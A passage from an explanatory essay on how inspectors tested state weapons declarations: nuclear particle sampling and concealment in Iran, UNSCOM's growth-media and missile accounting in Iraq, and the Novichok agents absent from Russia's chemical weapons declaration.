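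Inspectors cannot tell from the particles how much material there was. One gram of uranium oxide would make more than 100 billion particles of this size, so a few particles on a cloth could have come from a gram or a tonne. As with the particles on North Korea's papers, inspectors can rarely measure their age. Dust also travels on machinery, so inspectors may find a particle thousands of kilometres from the plant that made it.

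Iran's defence relied on this last point. Its officials said that the highly enriched particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. By February 2004 the IAEA had three reasons to doubt this:

- Parts made in Iran carried mostly low-enriched uranium, while imported parts carried both kinds.
- The contamination at Kalaye differed from that at Natanz, though Iran blamed imported parts for both.
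- Particles of 36% enrichment came almost entirely from one room at Kalaye, in quantities that suggested more than traces, while the imported parts had hardly any.

Nine months and roughly 300 samples later, the IAEA concluded that the data tended to support Iran's explanation for much of the contamination, which was that it came from imported parts. Particles of uranium enriched to about 54% turned up on those parts and on rotors assembled from them. Iranian-made parts might have picked up uranium from testing equipment that had also handled imported ones. Samples from the Kalaye workshop contained practically no depleted uranium, the main by-product of enrichment, which should have been there if Iran had made the highly enriched material on the spot. But information from the supplier country suggested that some of the highly enriched particles had come from somewhere else.

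Inspectors needed parts from the source to go further, and in May 2005 Pakistan flew centrifuge components to the IAEA's laboratory (Arms Control Wonk, *IAEA Receives Pakistani Centrifuge Components, Uranium Samples*, 2005). That August, a Western diplomat told the Associated Press that the tests had traced the highly enriched uranium to imported equipment (*UN Agency Findings Support Iranian Claims on Uranium*, 2005).

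Iran had filed a false declaration and was hiding a few small experiments that had barely enriched any uranium. The most alarming particles most likely came from Pakistan, not from these experiments. An analyst who relied on the particles alone would have accused Iran of making near-weapons material and would probably have been wrong. The samples were still useful because, to explain them, Iran had to discuss foreign suppliers it had previously denied having.

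### What the "full picture" left out

Iran described its letter of 21 October 2003 as a full picture of its nuclear activities. According to the IAEA's report of November 2003, the letter disclosed the centrifuge tests, a laser enrichment programme that had used 30 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal, and experiments between 1988 and 1992 in which Iran had separated a small amount of plutonium.

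Iran had hidden some of this work by reporting the uranium it used as lost. In 1998 it reported losing 13.1 kilograms of uranium dioxide during fuel research. It had actually made about 6.9 kilograms of this material into targets for its research reactor, and some of those targets yielded the plutonium. Because a declared loss counts as a removal, Iran's accounts still balanced. Inspectors discovered another falsely reported loss in July 2003, when a laboratory found depleted uranium in a chemical form that Iran said it had never produced.

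The letter was still incomplete. In January 2004, Iran admitted that it had received drawings of a more advanced centrifuge, the P-2, in 1994, after the IAEA asked questions prompted partly by its enquiries in other countries. A private company in Tehran had built seven rotors for the P-2 and tested them without uranium. Inspectors also found two undeclared mass spectrometers that the laser programme had used. Iran said it had separated about 200 micrograms of plutonium, well below the amount the IAEA calculated from the declared irradiation.

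Iranian officials first said they had forgotten the P-2 under time pressure. They then argued that the letter was meant only to correct breaches of the basic safeguards agreement, which does not cover centrifuge research without nuclear material. Hassan Rouhani, who was handling the negotiations and later became president, told reporters that Iran had not thought it necessary to report the research, according to IRNA's *Iran Says it was Not Necessary to Give Full Report to IAEA* (2004). The legal point is fair, but Iran had called its letter a "complete centrifuge R&D chronology", and without the P-2 it was incomplete. The IAEA found it hard to understand how officials could have forgotten the P-2, since Iran had moved the P-2 equipment to the company where it was hiding the machines from Kalaye.

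In November 2003 the IAEA had no evidence that any of Iran's undeclared work was part of a weapons programme. By November 2011 it had enough evidence to publish an account of suspected Iranian work on a nuclear explosive, and in December 2015 it concluded that Iran had carried out such work in a coordinated effort before the end of 2003. An archive stolen in 2018 provided far more detail.

### The archive

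In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took tens of thousands of pages and computer files. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented them that April as the records of an Iranian project to build nuclear weapons, which had wound down in 2003, but Iran said they were fake.

Israel gave the IAEA and several governments access to the material, and let some outside experts examine part of it. They could compare it with the IAEA's 2011 report on the same suspected project. Agreement between the two is only limited evidence that the material is authentic, because a forger could have read the report, and some of the IAEA's earlier information had also come from foreign intelligence services.

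Site visits were a stronger test of the archive. In 2019, inspectors went to Turquzabad, a warehouse site that Netanyahu had named publicly, and in 2020 they went to Varamin and a place the IAEA calls "Marivan". Iran had declared none of the three. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors found, at all three sites, uranium particles produced by human processing. Forgery would not explain these particles, but they do not prove that every page is authentic, since Israel could have known about real sites from other spying.

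Iran maintained that it had no undeclared sites. In its official reply to the IAEA's findings in 2025, it said its security authorities had found further clues that sabotage or a "malicious act" had caused the contamination. Particle analysis cannot rule this out, because planted uranium looks like any other uranium. For Marivan, Iran also offered an innocent explanation, equipment from an old mining laboratory, which the agency accepted in 2023 as a possible source of the particles. The agency did not accept Iran's explanations for Varamin and Turquzabad.

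In May 2025 the agency concluded that Marivan, Varamin and a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). At Lavisan-Shian, Iran had used a disc of uranium metal at least twice in 2003 to make explosively driven neutron sources, which can start the chain reaction in a bomb. Malaya's *Damning IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* adds that Iran kept material or heavily contaminated equipment from the programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. If the agency is right, this military programme was the largest omission from the "full picture" of 2003.

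The evidence for these findings is uneven. Iran had bulldozed Lavisan-Shian before inspectors first arrived in 2004, and the agency saw no point in sampling it again. The vacuum equipment once stored there did carry particles enriched to 36% and 54%, as Arms Control Wonk (2012) recounts, but Iran blamed the supplier for those too, and they are not evidence of a metal disc. The finding about the neutron sources must therefore depend much more on documents than the findings about Varamin and Turquzabad. The uranium itself is a better lead. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025), from Albright's institute, notes that the agency now connects the four sites with nuclear material missing from Iran's accounts.

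### Intelligence from an enemy

North Korea complained in 1993 that the IAEA was using intelligence from North Korea's enemies, and Iran makes the same complaint about intelligence from Israel. The complaint has considerable merit, since an enemy may forge what it hands over, as somebody forged the documents about Iraq buying uranium in Niger. Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Iran cannot send inspectors to Israeli sites in return. *Iran response to IAEA board report* (2025), by a long-standing member of the agency's safeguards staff, rejects Iran's charge that the department has become political but grants that some of Iran's points "ring true".

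An agency that ignored hostile sources would have few sources left, since friends of a government seldom report its secret sites. A tip should be enough to justify a question or a visit, but a finding should require other evidence. Outside tips about Iran in 2003 had a mixed record. At Kolahdouz, an industrial complex in Tehran, inspectors saw no sign of the enrichment work that published reports had alleged. In August they visited two alleged sites near Hashtgerd. One, Ramandeh, seemed to be doing agricultural research. The other, Lashkar Ab'ad, looked like an ordinary laser laboratory, but Iran admitted that autumn that it had enriched uranium there.

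Iran's stronger objection is that an air force could use the information inspectors collect, such as the coordinates of buildings and the stocks they hold, to choose targets. Whether or not anyone has misused IAEA data in this way, a state that expects an attack has a reason to keep inspectors out even if it has nothing to hide.

### After the attacks

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, for the first time in almost 20 years. Iran said it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. Another war began on 28 February 2026, with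 more strikes on nuclear facilities.

The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% is 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock represents about ten:

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

The IAEA aims to check such material every month. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the size, composition or location of the stock. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that nobody had diverted declared material. This is a much more basic failure than those of 2003, when inspectors doubted whether Iran's declaration was complete, because they now cannot check whether it is correct.

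IAEA inspectors can still visit Bushehr, Iran's undamaged nuclear power station, and it was the only place they inspected in the most recent quarter. Iran cites security and an American reward for information about its nuclear programme as reasons for restricting access (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

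Inspectors would have to find and weigh the containers to learn how much of Iran's stockpile of 60% enriched uranium is left. Swipes of the rubble could confirm only that Iran had kept the uranium there, which it has never denied. Swipes could be more useful at the new plant in Isfahan, where they might show whether Iran has ever used uranium there. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about that plant. The agency has never been inside, and The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that it does not know exactly where the plant is.

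## Purchase records, a defector and hidden papers in Iraq, 1991 to 1998

After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA and UNSCOM the power to inspect any site in Iraq at any time, a power inspectors have never had in Iran. Sanctions were to stay in place until Iraq had disarmed. Iraq still left large parts of its weapons programmes out of its declarations for four years.

Iraq's nuclear declarations were the first to be exposed. In April 1991 it declared no uranium enrichment. Soon afterwards a defecting Iraqi engineer told American officials about a large project to enrich uranium with electromagnets, and American satellites photographed Iraqis moving the equipment. On 28 June inspectors caught up with a convoy carrying it near Fallujah. Guards fired over the inspectors' heads, but the inspectors photographed the convoy, and on 7 July Iraq admitted that it had worked on three methods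 of enrichment. That September another team found papers on bomb design in Baghdad, and Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days while trying to get the papers back.

Iraq's corrected account was still false in places. Iraq described its centrifuge project in detail but maintained for years that the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, its known nuclear centre, when the project was actually centred at Rashdiyah. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* records that an IAEA official asked the Iraqi general Hussein Kamel about this in August 1995, and Kamel replied that the aim had been to divert attention.

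Biological weapons were harder to find because the equipment is smaller and has ordinary uses. According to the United Nations (2003), Iraq had converted its main germ weapons plant, Al Hakam, to civilian use before UNSCOM first inspected it in 1991. The inspectors saw fermenters that were making, or were meant to make, yeast for animal feed.

### Seventeen tonnes of growth media

In May 1992 Iraq declared that it had run a small defensive research programme on germ warfare. It said that ten people had worked on three kinds of bacteria at a site called Salman Pak, had written ten papers and had stopped in autumn 1990. This false account was nearly accepted. The chronology CBW Events describes a 1994 report that concluded that UNSCOM now knew everything about Iraq's biological work, apart from technical omissions and oversights.

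In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it had collected and tried to draw up a material balance for Iraq's biological equipment and growth media. Growth media are the nutrients, usually sold as powders, in which laboratories grow bacteria. They were well suited to this kind of accounting because nobody can grow bacteria by the tonne without them, and because Iraq had bought its supply abroad, so the sales records were in other countries, where Iraq could not alter them.

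UNSCOM wrote to several governments in December 1994 to ask what their companies had sold Iraq. Intelligence experts cited by the news agency JTA said Israel supplied copies of records showing that a British company, Oxoid, had sold Iraq 10 tons of growth media in the 1980s. FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program* reports that inspectors also interviewed more than 50 Iraqis.

The United Nations published the result in April 1995. A state purchasing office had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media in 1988 alone. Iraq said the office had bought it for hospitals, which use small amounts to identify infections. But by Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. The balance looked like this:

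| Growth media | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Imported in 1988 | about 39 |
| Still in store in Iraq | about 22 |
| Missing | about 17 |
| Most that hospitals could have used from 1988 to 1994 | 1.4 |
| Missing even if hospitals had used no other supply | over 15 |

The missing 17 tonnes would have lasted Iraq's hospitals at least 85 years, and the manufacturer guaranteed the powder for only four or five.

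Iraq said the quantity was a one-off mistake. That did not explain why the office had bought only a few types of media, which were suitable for growing anthrax and botulinum bacteria but were not the types hospitals use most. The media had also come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospitals buy packs of a kilogram or less because media spoil quickly once opened. The office made further large purchases in 1989 and 1990, while the health ministry continued to place its usual small orders. These included a few kilograms of two media that the office had bought 2¼ tons of only months earlier.

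Iraq said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes of growth media to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. Hospitals in regions without riots had received none. Iraq had not resupplied the hospitals that supposedly lost their stock, though it had tonnes of the same media in good condition. It produced documents to show that the health ministry had received and distributed the media, then admitted that it had "recreated" the documents.

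According to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999), Iraqi officials later explained how they had constructed this story. In June 1991, shortly before the first biological inspection, they transferred leftover media from Al Hakam to Kimadia, the health ministry's supply company. Kimadia then forged papers showing that the media the weapons programme had used had gone to hospitals in the riot areas, where nobody could trace it. The false total should have equalled what the programme had consumed, because the forgers needed to account for all the missing media. UNSCOM hoped to use that total to estimate the programme's consumption, but in July 1998 Iraq undermined this method by announcing that some of the leftover media had stayed at Al Hakam.

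Other purchases also suggested a biological weapons programme. Iraq had bought four machines that could fill munitions with bacteria, and a dryer that could turn bacterial slurry into particles of 1 to 10 thousandths of a millimetre, a good size for spreading germs through the air. Iraq denied trying to order virulent strains of anthrax, but a foreign supplier confirmed that it had. The plans for Al Hakam included costly air filters for an animal house. When inspectors asked to see the ventilation plan for another building, the Iraqis said that page was lost.

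None of this proved that Iraq had made a weapon. The records showed what Iraq had bought, and the material balance showed that some of it was missing, but the missing powder might have spoiled in a warehouse or been waiting for a factory that was never finished. The April 1995 report concluded only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used some of the material to make agents for weapons. UNSCOM later described its view at the time more boldly. According to FAS, which draws on a 1996 report, UNSCOM had already reached the "unequivocal conclusion" that Iraq had produced biological weapons, and had confronted Iraq with this in February 1995. The April report's cautious wording fits the purchase records better, because they were very strong evidence that Iraq's declaration was false but much weaker evidence of what Iraq had done.

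### The admission of July 1995

Iraq denied everything in February. In March it submitted a new full, final and complete disclosure that listed the same ten researchers. UNSCOM did not even begin to verify it.

By then Iraq badly wanted the sanctions to end. In late May its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, offered a bargain to Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNSCOM. Iraq would "address" the biological issue in late June if UNSCOM and the IAEA stated that the chemical, missile and nuclear files were closed, and if Iraq's prospects then looked good. Ekeus reported to the Security Council in June that UNSCOM had achieved most of what the Council required on chemical weapons and missiles, but that Iraq had still not disclosed its biological programme.

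On 1 July 1995, in a short oral presentation in Baghdad, Iraq admitted for the first time that it had had an offensive biological weapons programme. It said that Al Hakam had produced large quantities of anthrax and of botulinum toxin, a poison that paralyses the muscles, but denied putting either into weapons.

This admission came five weeks before Hussein Kamel defected, so he cannot have caused it. UNSCOM attributes it to the growth media, and the purchase records were probably the main cause, since they had left Iraq with no believable account of 17 tonnes of powder. But Iraq had refused to make the admission since February despite the same figures. The hope of sanctions relief seems to explain the timing.

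Iraq then tried to admit only as much as it needed to explain the missing media. When UNSCOM's experts read a draft of the next declaration in late July, they suspected that the Iraqis had adjusted the agent production figures to account for a convincing amount of powder. The draft also omitted information wherever it might have revealed filled weapons or a role for the military. The experts strongly advised Iraq not to submit the document, but Iraq submitted it on 4 August. The next day, Aziz told Ekeus that Iraq would end all cooperation unless the Security Council had made progress towards lifting the sanctions by 31 August.

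### Hussein Kamel's defection

General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's banned weapons programmes for much of their history. He left Baghdad on 7 August and the next day reached Jordan, where he received asylum. Ekeus had just returned to New York with the Iraqi ultimatum, which he passed to the Security Council on 10 August.

Iraq abandoned its position within a week. On 13 August Ekeus received a letter from General Amer Rashid, the oil minister, inviting him back to Baghdad. Rashid wrote that Kamel had been hiding important information from the inspectors. Kamel had supposedly ordered technical staff to keep quiet and not to tell Aziz or Rashid about these orders. On 14 August Aziz withdrew the deadline.

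Ekeus arrived on 17 August. That evening Iraqi officials told him to disregard the declaration they had handed him 13 days earlier and described a much larger programme. Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents shortly before the Gulf War, according to the United Nations note of October 1995. One hundred of the bombs held botulinum toxin, 50 held anthrax and 16 held aflatoxin, a fungal poison that causes liver cancer. Iraq had deployed the weapons at four sites in January 1991 and kept them there throughout the war. Over the next two days officials also admitted that Iraq had built its own engines for Scud-type missiles.

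Aziz maintained that Kamel had kept all this from the senior leadership. There are good reasons to doubt it:

- Aziz had spent May and June bargaining over when Iraq would address the biological issue, which makes little sense if he believed there was nothing to disclose.
- In September, weeks after Kamel had gone, Iraqi officials were still insisting that their chemical declaration was complete.
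- Iraq later acknowledged that it had decided in 1991 to limit its disclosures so that it could keep banned weapons.

Kamel treated the accusation as a joke when he met Ekeus in Jordan on 22 August. His denial is weak evidence, since he had a strong motive to blame the government he had fled. He had been in charge of the programmes and may well have ordered people to hide things, but it is much harder to believe that the president and his deputy prime minister did not know.

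The record of the meeting in Jordan is a rather weak source on germ weapons. Ekeus brought a diagram of the programme, and Kamel mostly agreed with it. Asked about missile warheads, Kamel said there had been very few. Ekeus suggested 25, the figure Iraq had given him five days earlier, and Kamel said yes. He could not remember the names of several agents. He was more useful on other matters, saying, for instance, that the Special Guards were hiding two Scud launchers and that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons.

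Kamel's defection mattered mainly because Iraq feared what he would reveal. The aviation journalist Allan George reported that people thought Iraq had disclosed its missile engines to pre-empt him. Iraq probably admitted to having filled bombs and warheads for the same reason. UNSCOM's accounting had not produced clear proof of those weapons, and on 5 August Iraq had been preparing to end the inspections. Without the defection, UNSCOM might have spent years arguing about how much anthrax Al Hakam had made.

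A defector can have this effect even if his memory is poor, as long as his government does not know what he remembers. The government has to guess which secrets he has revealed, so it may confess to more than he could have told. But it tends not to go beyond what it thinks he knows. Iraq said little in August about the nerve agent VX, and inspectors learned about it from papers.

### The boxes in the chicken house

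Iraq had long claimed that in 1991 it ordered all documents on its banned programmes destroyed. UNSCOM never believed this, because the programmes had cost billions of dollars and no state would willingly throw away everything it had learned from them.

On 20 August 1995, Ekeus complained publicly that Iraq had not handed over a single document to support its new account. Shortly afterwards, as his team was preparing to leave for the airfield, General Rashid asked him to stop on the way at a farm that Rashid said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, the inspectors found metal and wooden boxes packed with papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes, photographs and some banned missile parts. There were well over half a million pages, most of them about the nuclear programme.

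Kamel denied having hidden the papers there, and later testimony by Iraqi officials suggests that he was not solely responsible. They told UNSCOM that in the summer of 1991 a "high authority" had ordered the directors of weapons sites to pack their important documents, and that men from the special security organisations had then collected the boxes without written orders or receipts. Someone in the government evidently knew where the boxes were in August 1995, and the convenient timing suggests that the government chose which ones the inspectors would find.

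The selection was certainly incomplete, since the boxes contained nothing from the headquarters that had managed the weapons programmes and nothing from the defence ministry's archives, which Iraqi officials described as intact and detailed. The farm documents were good evidence for what they described, but they could not prove that Iraq had done no work on a subject they left out.

They were most valuable on chemical weapons. VX is an oily nerve agent that kills through the skin and persists much longer than sarin. In March 1995 Iraq had declared that it worked on VX only from April 1987 to September 1988, made it only on a laboratory scale and gave up because the product was poor and unstable. The documents and the admissions they forced gave a very different picture:

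| | Iraq's declaration of March 1995 | UNSCOM's findings by October 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of VX work | April 1987 to September 1988 | May 1985 or earlier to December 1990 |
| Scale | Laboratory | Industrial |
| Storage | Unstable, so Iraq gave up | Iraq had solved the problem |

In one 1989 paper, an Iraqi official proposed a strategic store of a chemical one step away from VX, for use "at any time if needed". In September 1995 Iraq admitted making 65 tonnes of choline in 1990, enough for about 90 tonnes of VX, the only agent for which it used the ingredient. The documents also showed at least $100 million of undeclared purchases for Iraq's main chemical weapons establishment.

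There was solid evidence that Iraq had produced the ingredients for VX on a large scale, but it was less clear how much VX it had made from them. Iraq eventually declared 3.9 tonnes. It supplied documents for its production in 1988, but nothing that UNSCOM could verify for 1990. Iraq had the capacity to make 90 tonnes, but that does not show that it made that much.

UNSCOM wrote in 1999 that the farm papers had not added much to its overall understanding of Iraq's biological programme. Only about 200 documents in the boxes concerned the programme, and many of those were articles copied from foreign scientific journals. Either Iraq's most secret programme left fewer records than the others, or the people who packed the boxes left records out.

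The discoveries also undid some of UNSCOM's earlier work. In June, it had been close to settling its accounts of Iraq's missiles and chemical weapons. Iraq now said that some warheads and bombs it had previously listed as chemical weapons had been biological weapons, so UNSCOM could no longer rely on its chemical weapons accounting either.

### Why Iraq declared too much destruction

After the Gulf War, Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and secretly kept 85, about two-thirds of its force, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). In March 1992 it admitted having kept missiles but said it had already destroyed them. Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes Iraq's claim that it had not fully documented the destruction, which left Iraq some freedom in choosing how many missiles to report as destroyed.

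It could not choose the total so freely. Iraq had bought its Scuds from the Soviet Union, and the supplier gave UNSCOM the delivery figures and the serial numbers of the engines. Each of the 819 missiles therefore had to appear somewhere in Iraq's accounts. This is the version that UNSCOM published in 1999:

| What happened to the imported missiles | Number |
|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 |
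| Fired in the war with Iran | 516 |
| Used in development tests and experiments, 1985 to 1990 | 69 |
| Fired in the Gulf War | 93 |
| Destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision, 1991 | 48 |
| Destroyed by Iraq alone, 1991 | 85 |
| Total | 819 |

Suppose Iraq wanted to conceal four of the development tests because questions about them would lead inspectors to its work on engines. If it declared only 65 tests, four missiles would be unaccounted for and inspectors would suspect a hidden stock. Iraq could avoid this by adding four to the number of missiles it claimed to have destroyed. The total would again be 819, with 89 in the last row.

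Iraq appears to have done something like this to reach its declared figure of 89, though the actual figures were less consistent. In October 1995 UNSCOM counted 83, which meant that Iraq had invented six, but later Iraqi accounts gave 85. UNSCOM dug up the remains in 1996 and 1997, and its laboratories identified engines from 83 of them. In November 1997 UNSCOM's members accepted that they could account for 817 of the 819 imported missiles.

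Overstating how many missiles it had destroyed was dangerous for Iraq, because a state hiding six missiles would declare the same false figure as one that had used six in secret tests. UNSCOM could tell these cases apart only by excavating scrap metal and matching it to the supplier's records.

UNSCOM could not draw up such a balance for the missiles that Iraq had built itself, because no foreign supplier could provide a total. According to FAS, Iraq said it had made about 80 main parts for its home-made engines, rejected 53 as unfit, used 17 in tests and destroyed the last 10. These figures add up to 80, but they all came from Iraq.

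### What UNSCOM could not settle by 1999

UNSCOM's confidence in January 1999 depended largely on how the weapons had disappeared. It was most confident about items it had counted before their destruction, less confident about those Iraq said it had lost in the 1991 bombing, and least confident about those Iraq had destroyed on its own.

Inspectors had found no remains of about 50 conventional missile warheads, or of seven home-made missiles that Iraq listed as destroyed. Iraq had no documents showing that it had destroyed over 500 tonnes of missile propellant. Iraq also said it had lost 550 artillery shells of mustard gas shortly after the war and that the contents would have decayed long ago. But in 1998 inspectors tested a dozen similar shells and found the mustard to be 94 to 97% pure.

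In July 1998 an inspector found a document listing the chemical munitions that Iraq had used in the 1980s. It showed about 6,000 fewer bombs than Iraq had declared using. If the list was correct, Iraq should have had more bombs left in 1991 than its declaration implied. Iraqi officials took the document from the inspector and refused to return it. The list could have been incomplete, so the discrepancy does not show that 6,000 bombs still existed, but Iraq made that explanation more plausible by taking the document away.

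UNSCOM had also found traces of chemicals left by decaying nerve agents, particularly VX, on fragments of missile warheads. Iraq denied that it had ever filled a weapon with VX, and the two sides had not resolved the dispute.

The biological account was the worst. Panels of international experts reviewed Iraq's later declarations four times in 1997 and 1998 and found them inadequate each time. Iraq kept changing its figures to fit the latest evidence. It first declared 166 biological bombs, then changed the number to 157 after giving UNSCOM a diary entry that recorded the destruction of 157 bombs. It declared five anthrax warheads, but laboratories then found traces of anthrax on the remains of at least seven. In July 1998 an Iraqi official suggested that the numbers for anthrax and botulinum toxin might have been reversed, which would mean 16 anthrax warheads and five botulinum warheads.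 Neither version matched all the physical evidence.

By then Iraq had an account of its growth media in which almost everything added up. For peptone, one of the four main types, it ran as follows:

1,500 kg bought = 45 kg used + 705 kg lost + 750 kg remaining

Iraq said that thieves had taken most of the lost peptone from a school where Al Hakam staff had stored it during the war. UNSCOM had reason to believe that the school had never held any media, and thought that Iraq had calculated the loss so that the balance would be zero. Iran similarly reported as lost the uranium it had used in secret experiments. Iraq's entries for the media it had used were also unreliable, because officials had calculated them from their own estimates of how much agent they had made. Iraq had also left at least 600 kilograms of imports out of the declaration.

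UNSCOM calculated the smallest amount that must still be missing. It started from the imports it knew about, then subtracted what it had destroyed itself and whatever it could accept of Iraq's figures for use and loss. The remainder was 460 kilograms of casein, 80 of thioglycollate broth, 520 of yeast extract and 1,100 of peptone:

460 + 80 + 520 + 1,100 = 2,160 kg

Although the programme had forged its records, the gap was only about 5% of the roughly 40 tonnes that Iraq admitted importing in 1988. But it included 520 kilograms of yeast extract, enough for 26,000 litres of anthrax, over three times what Iraq had declared. UNSCOM had no information about what had happened to the powder, which could have been hidden, used or thrown away. Some of the gap might have come from mislabelled drums, since many containers had been open when inspectors counted them.

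In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused because Security Council resolutions required Iraq to disclose everything and UNSCOM to verify the disclosures. Iraq also controlled nearly all the evidence. But *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, concluded that the secret destruction of weapons and papers had made a full accounting impossible. It judged that after so many false statements, Iraq could hardly have produced evidence that would remove all doubt, even if it had nothing left to declare.

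Iraq complained that inspectors would always ask for more and that the inspections were a pretext for keeping the sanctions. It also accused UNSCOM of collecting intelligence for hostile governments. In its review, UNMOVIC acknowledged a strong perception that UNSCOM was under American influence, and it considered complete independence essential for any future inspectors. UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return.

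## Novichok agents missing from Russia's chemical weapons declaration

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the largest stock in the world. The Chemical Weapons Convention bound it from 5 December 1997, so its declaration was due in early January 1998. On 27 September 2017, Russia finished work at its last destruction plant, in Kizner, and the OPCW (2017) announced the full destruction of the 39,967 tonnes "possessed by the Russian Federation". International inspectors had verified the work at seven plants, and the OPCW gave a Russian deputy minister a certificate marking its completion.

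The organisation's deputy head spoke more carefully that day, referring in *Ceremony marking the closure of Kizner Chemical Weapons Destruction Facility* (Rao, 2017) to the stockpiles "declared by" Russia. Inspectors could vouch only for those stockpiles because they had not established that Russia's list was complete. Less than six months later, a former Russian intelligence officer was poisoned in England with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared.

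### Mirzayanov's disclosure

The agent was one of the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents named after the Russian word for "newcomer". Nerve agents, which include sarin and VX, kill by disrupting the nerves' control of the body. *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025) gives the findings of a British public inquiry led by a retired judge. According to the report, the Soviet Union began developing the Novichoks in the 1970s in a secret programme called Foliant, run by a state chemistry institute in Moscow. The Soviet government announced in 1987 that it had stopped producing chemical weapons, but its scientists reportedly kept creating new Novichoks until about 1990.

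Vil Mirzayanov, an analytical chemist, worked at the institute from 1965 until January 1992, by the end as head of the department that protected it from foreign technical spying. His wife told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that he had first tried to warn the world in a Moscow tabloid in 1991. The West did not react, but his superiors noticed, and he was among the first to lose their jobs when the institute cut its staff. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, wrote in the weekly *Moscow News* that Russia had secretly tested a new and extremely powerful chemical weapon.

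The Security Ministry, which had succeeded the KGB, detained both men that October. It released Fyodorov after a day and held Mirzayanov for 12 days on a charge of disclosing state secrets. In January 1994 he refused to attend his closed trial, which he called a Stalinist farce (Los Angeles Times, 1994), and he went back to jail for about a month. Russia's chief prosecutor dropped the case on 11 March, largely because of Western pressure, according to an article by the journalist David Wise (reprinted in the Congressional Record, 1994). Mirzayanov sued and won damages, but another court overturned the award (The Moscow Times, *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov*). He has lived in the United States since 1996.

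Russia made his story more believable by prosecuting him. The Security Ministry said the article had revealed a state secret about developments in chemical technology, according to The Moscow Times' *Scientists Arrested For Article*. That is hard to reconcile with Russia's later position that there was never a Novichok programme.

But Mirzayanov's inside knowledge ended almost six years before Russia filed its declaration. In 1994 The Independent pointed out that the research he described would break promises by Mikhail Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin, but no international agreement. Russia could in principle have destroyed all its Novichok agents before the Convention bound it.

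### What would make the declaration false

In 1997 the Novichoks were on none of the Convention's three lists of chemicals, called schedules. The Convention still covered them, because it counts any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a purpose the treaty permits and holds only types and amounts that fit that purpose. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) calls this rule the general-purpose criterion. The schedules mainly determine which laboratories and factories must report their work and receive routine inspections.

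Protection against chemical weapons is a permitted purpose, so a defence laboratory may keep a little nerve agent to test gas masks or antidotes. If an army fills shells with the same agent, it has chemical weapons and must declare them, whether or not the agent is on a list.

Russia's declaration was therefore false if, in late 1997, Russia held Novichoks as weapons or in amounts too large for protective research. It was also false if it left out a site that Russia had used mainly to develop them as weapons at any time since 1946, even if no agent survived. The declaration is not public, so outsiders cannot check which sites it lists. But The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact* quotes Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Alexander Shulgin, as saying in March 2018 that Russia had never had a programme called "novichok". His denial makes it unlikely that Russia declared any site as a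 place where it had developed Novichoks.

If Russia had no Novichoks in 1997 and made some later, it broke the Convention's ban on production, but its original declaration could still have been accurate.

### Salisbury and Amesbury

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer convicted of treason in Russia, collapsed in Salisbury with his daughter Yulia. Both survived. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down identified a Novichok in samples from the patients, and the British government asked the OPCW for an independent check. An OPCW team arrived on 19 March and obtained samples from the Skripals, a poisoned policeman and several contaminated places. Laboratories in other countries found the same agent in a very pure form.

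On 30 June Dawn Sturgess fell ill in Amesbury, about seven miles from Salisbury, after spraying her wrists from what looked like a bottle of perfume. Her partner, Charlie Rowley, had probably picked it up somewhere in public. She died on 8 July. The OPCW sent another team, and two foreign laboratories found the same Novichok in the bottle and in samples from Sturgess and Rowley. The laboratories worked to strict deadlines and did not try to establish whether the agent came from the same batch as the one used in Salisbury. Later British tests found this highly likely.

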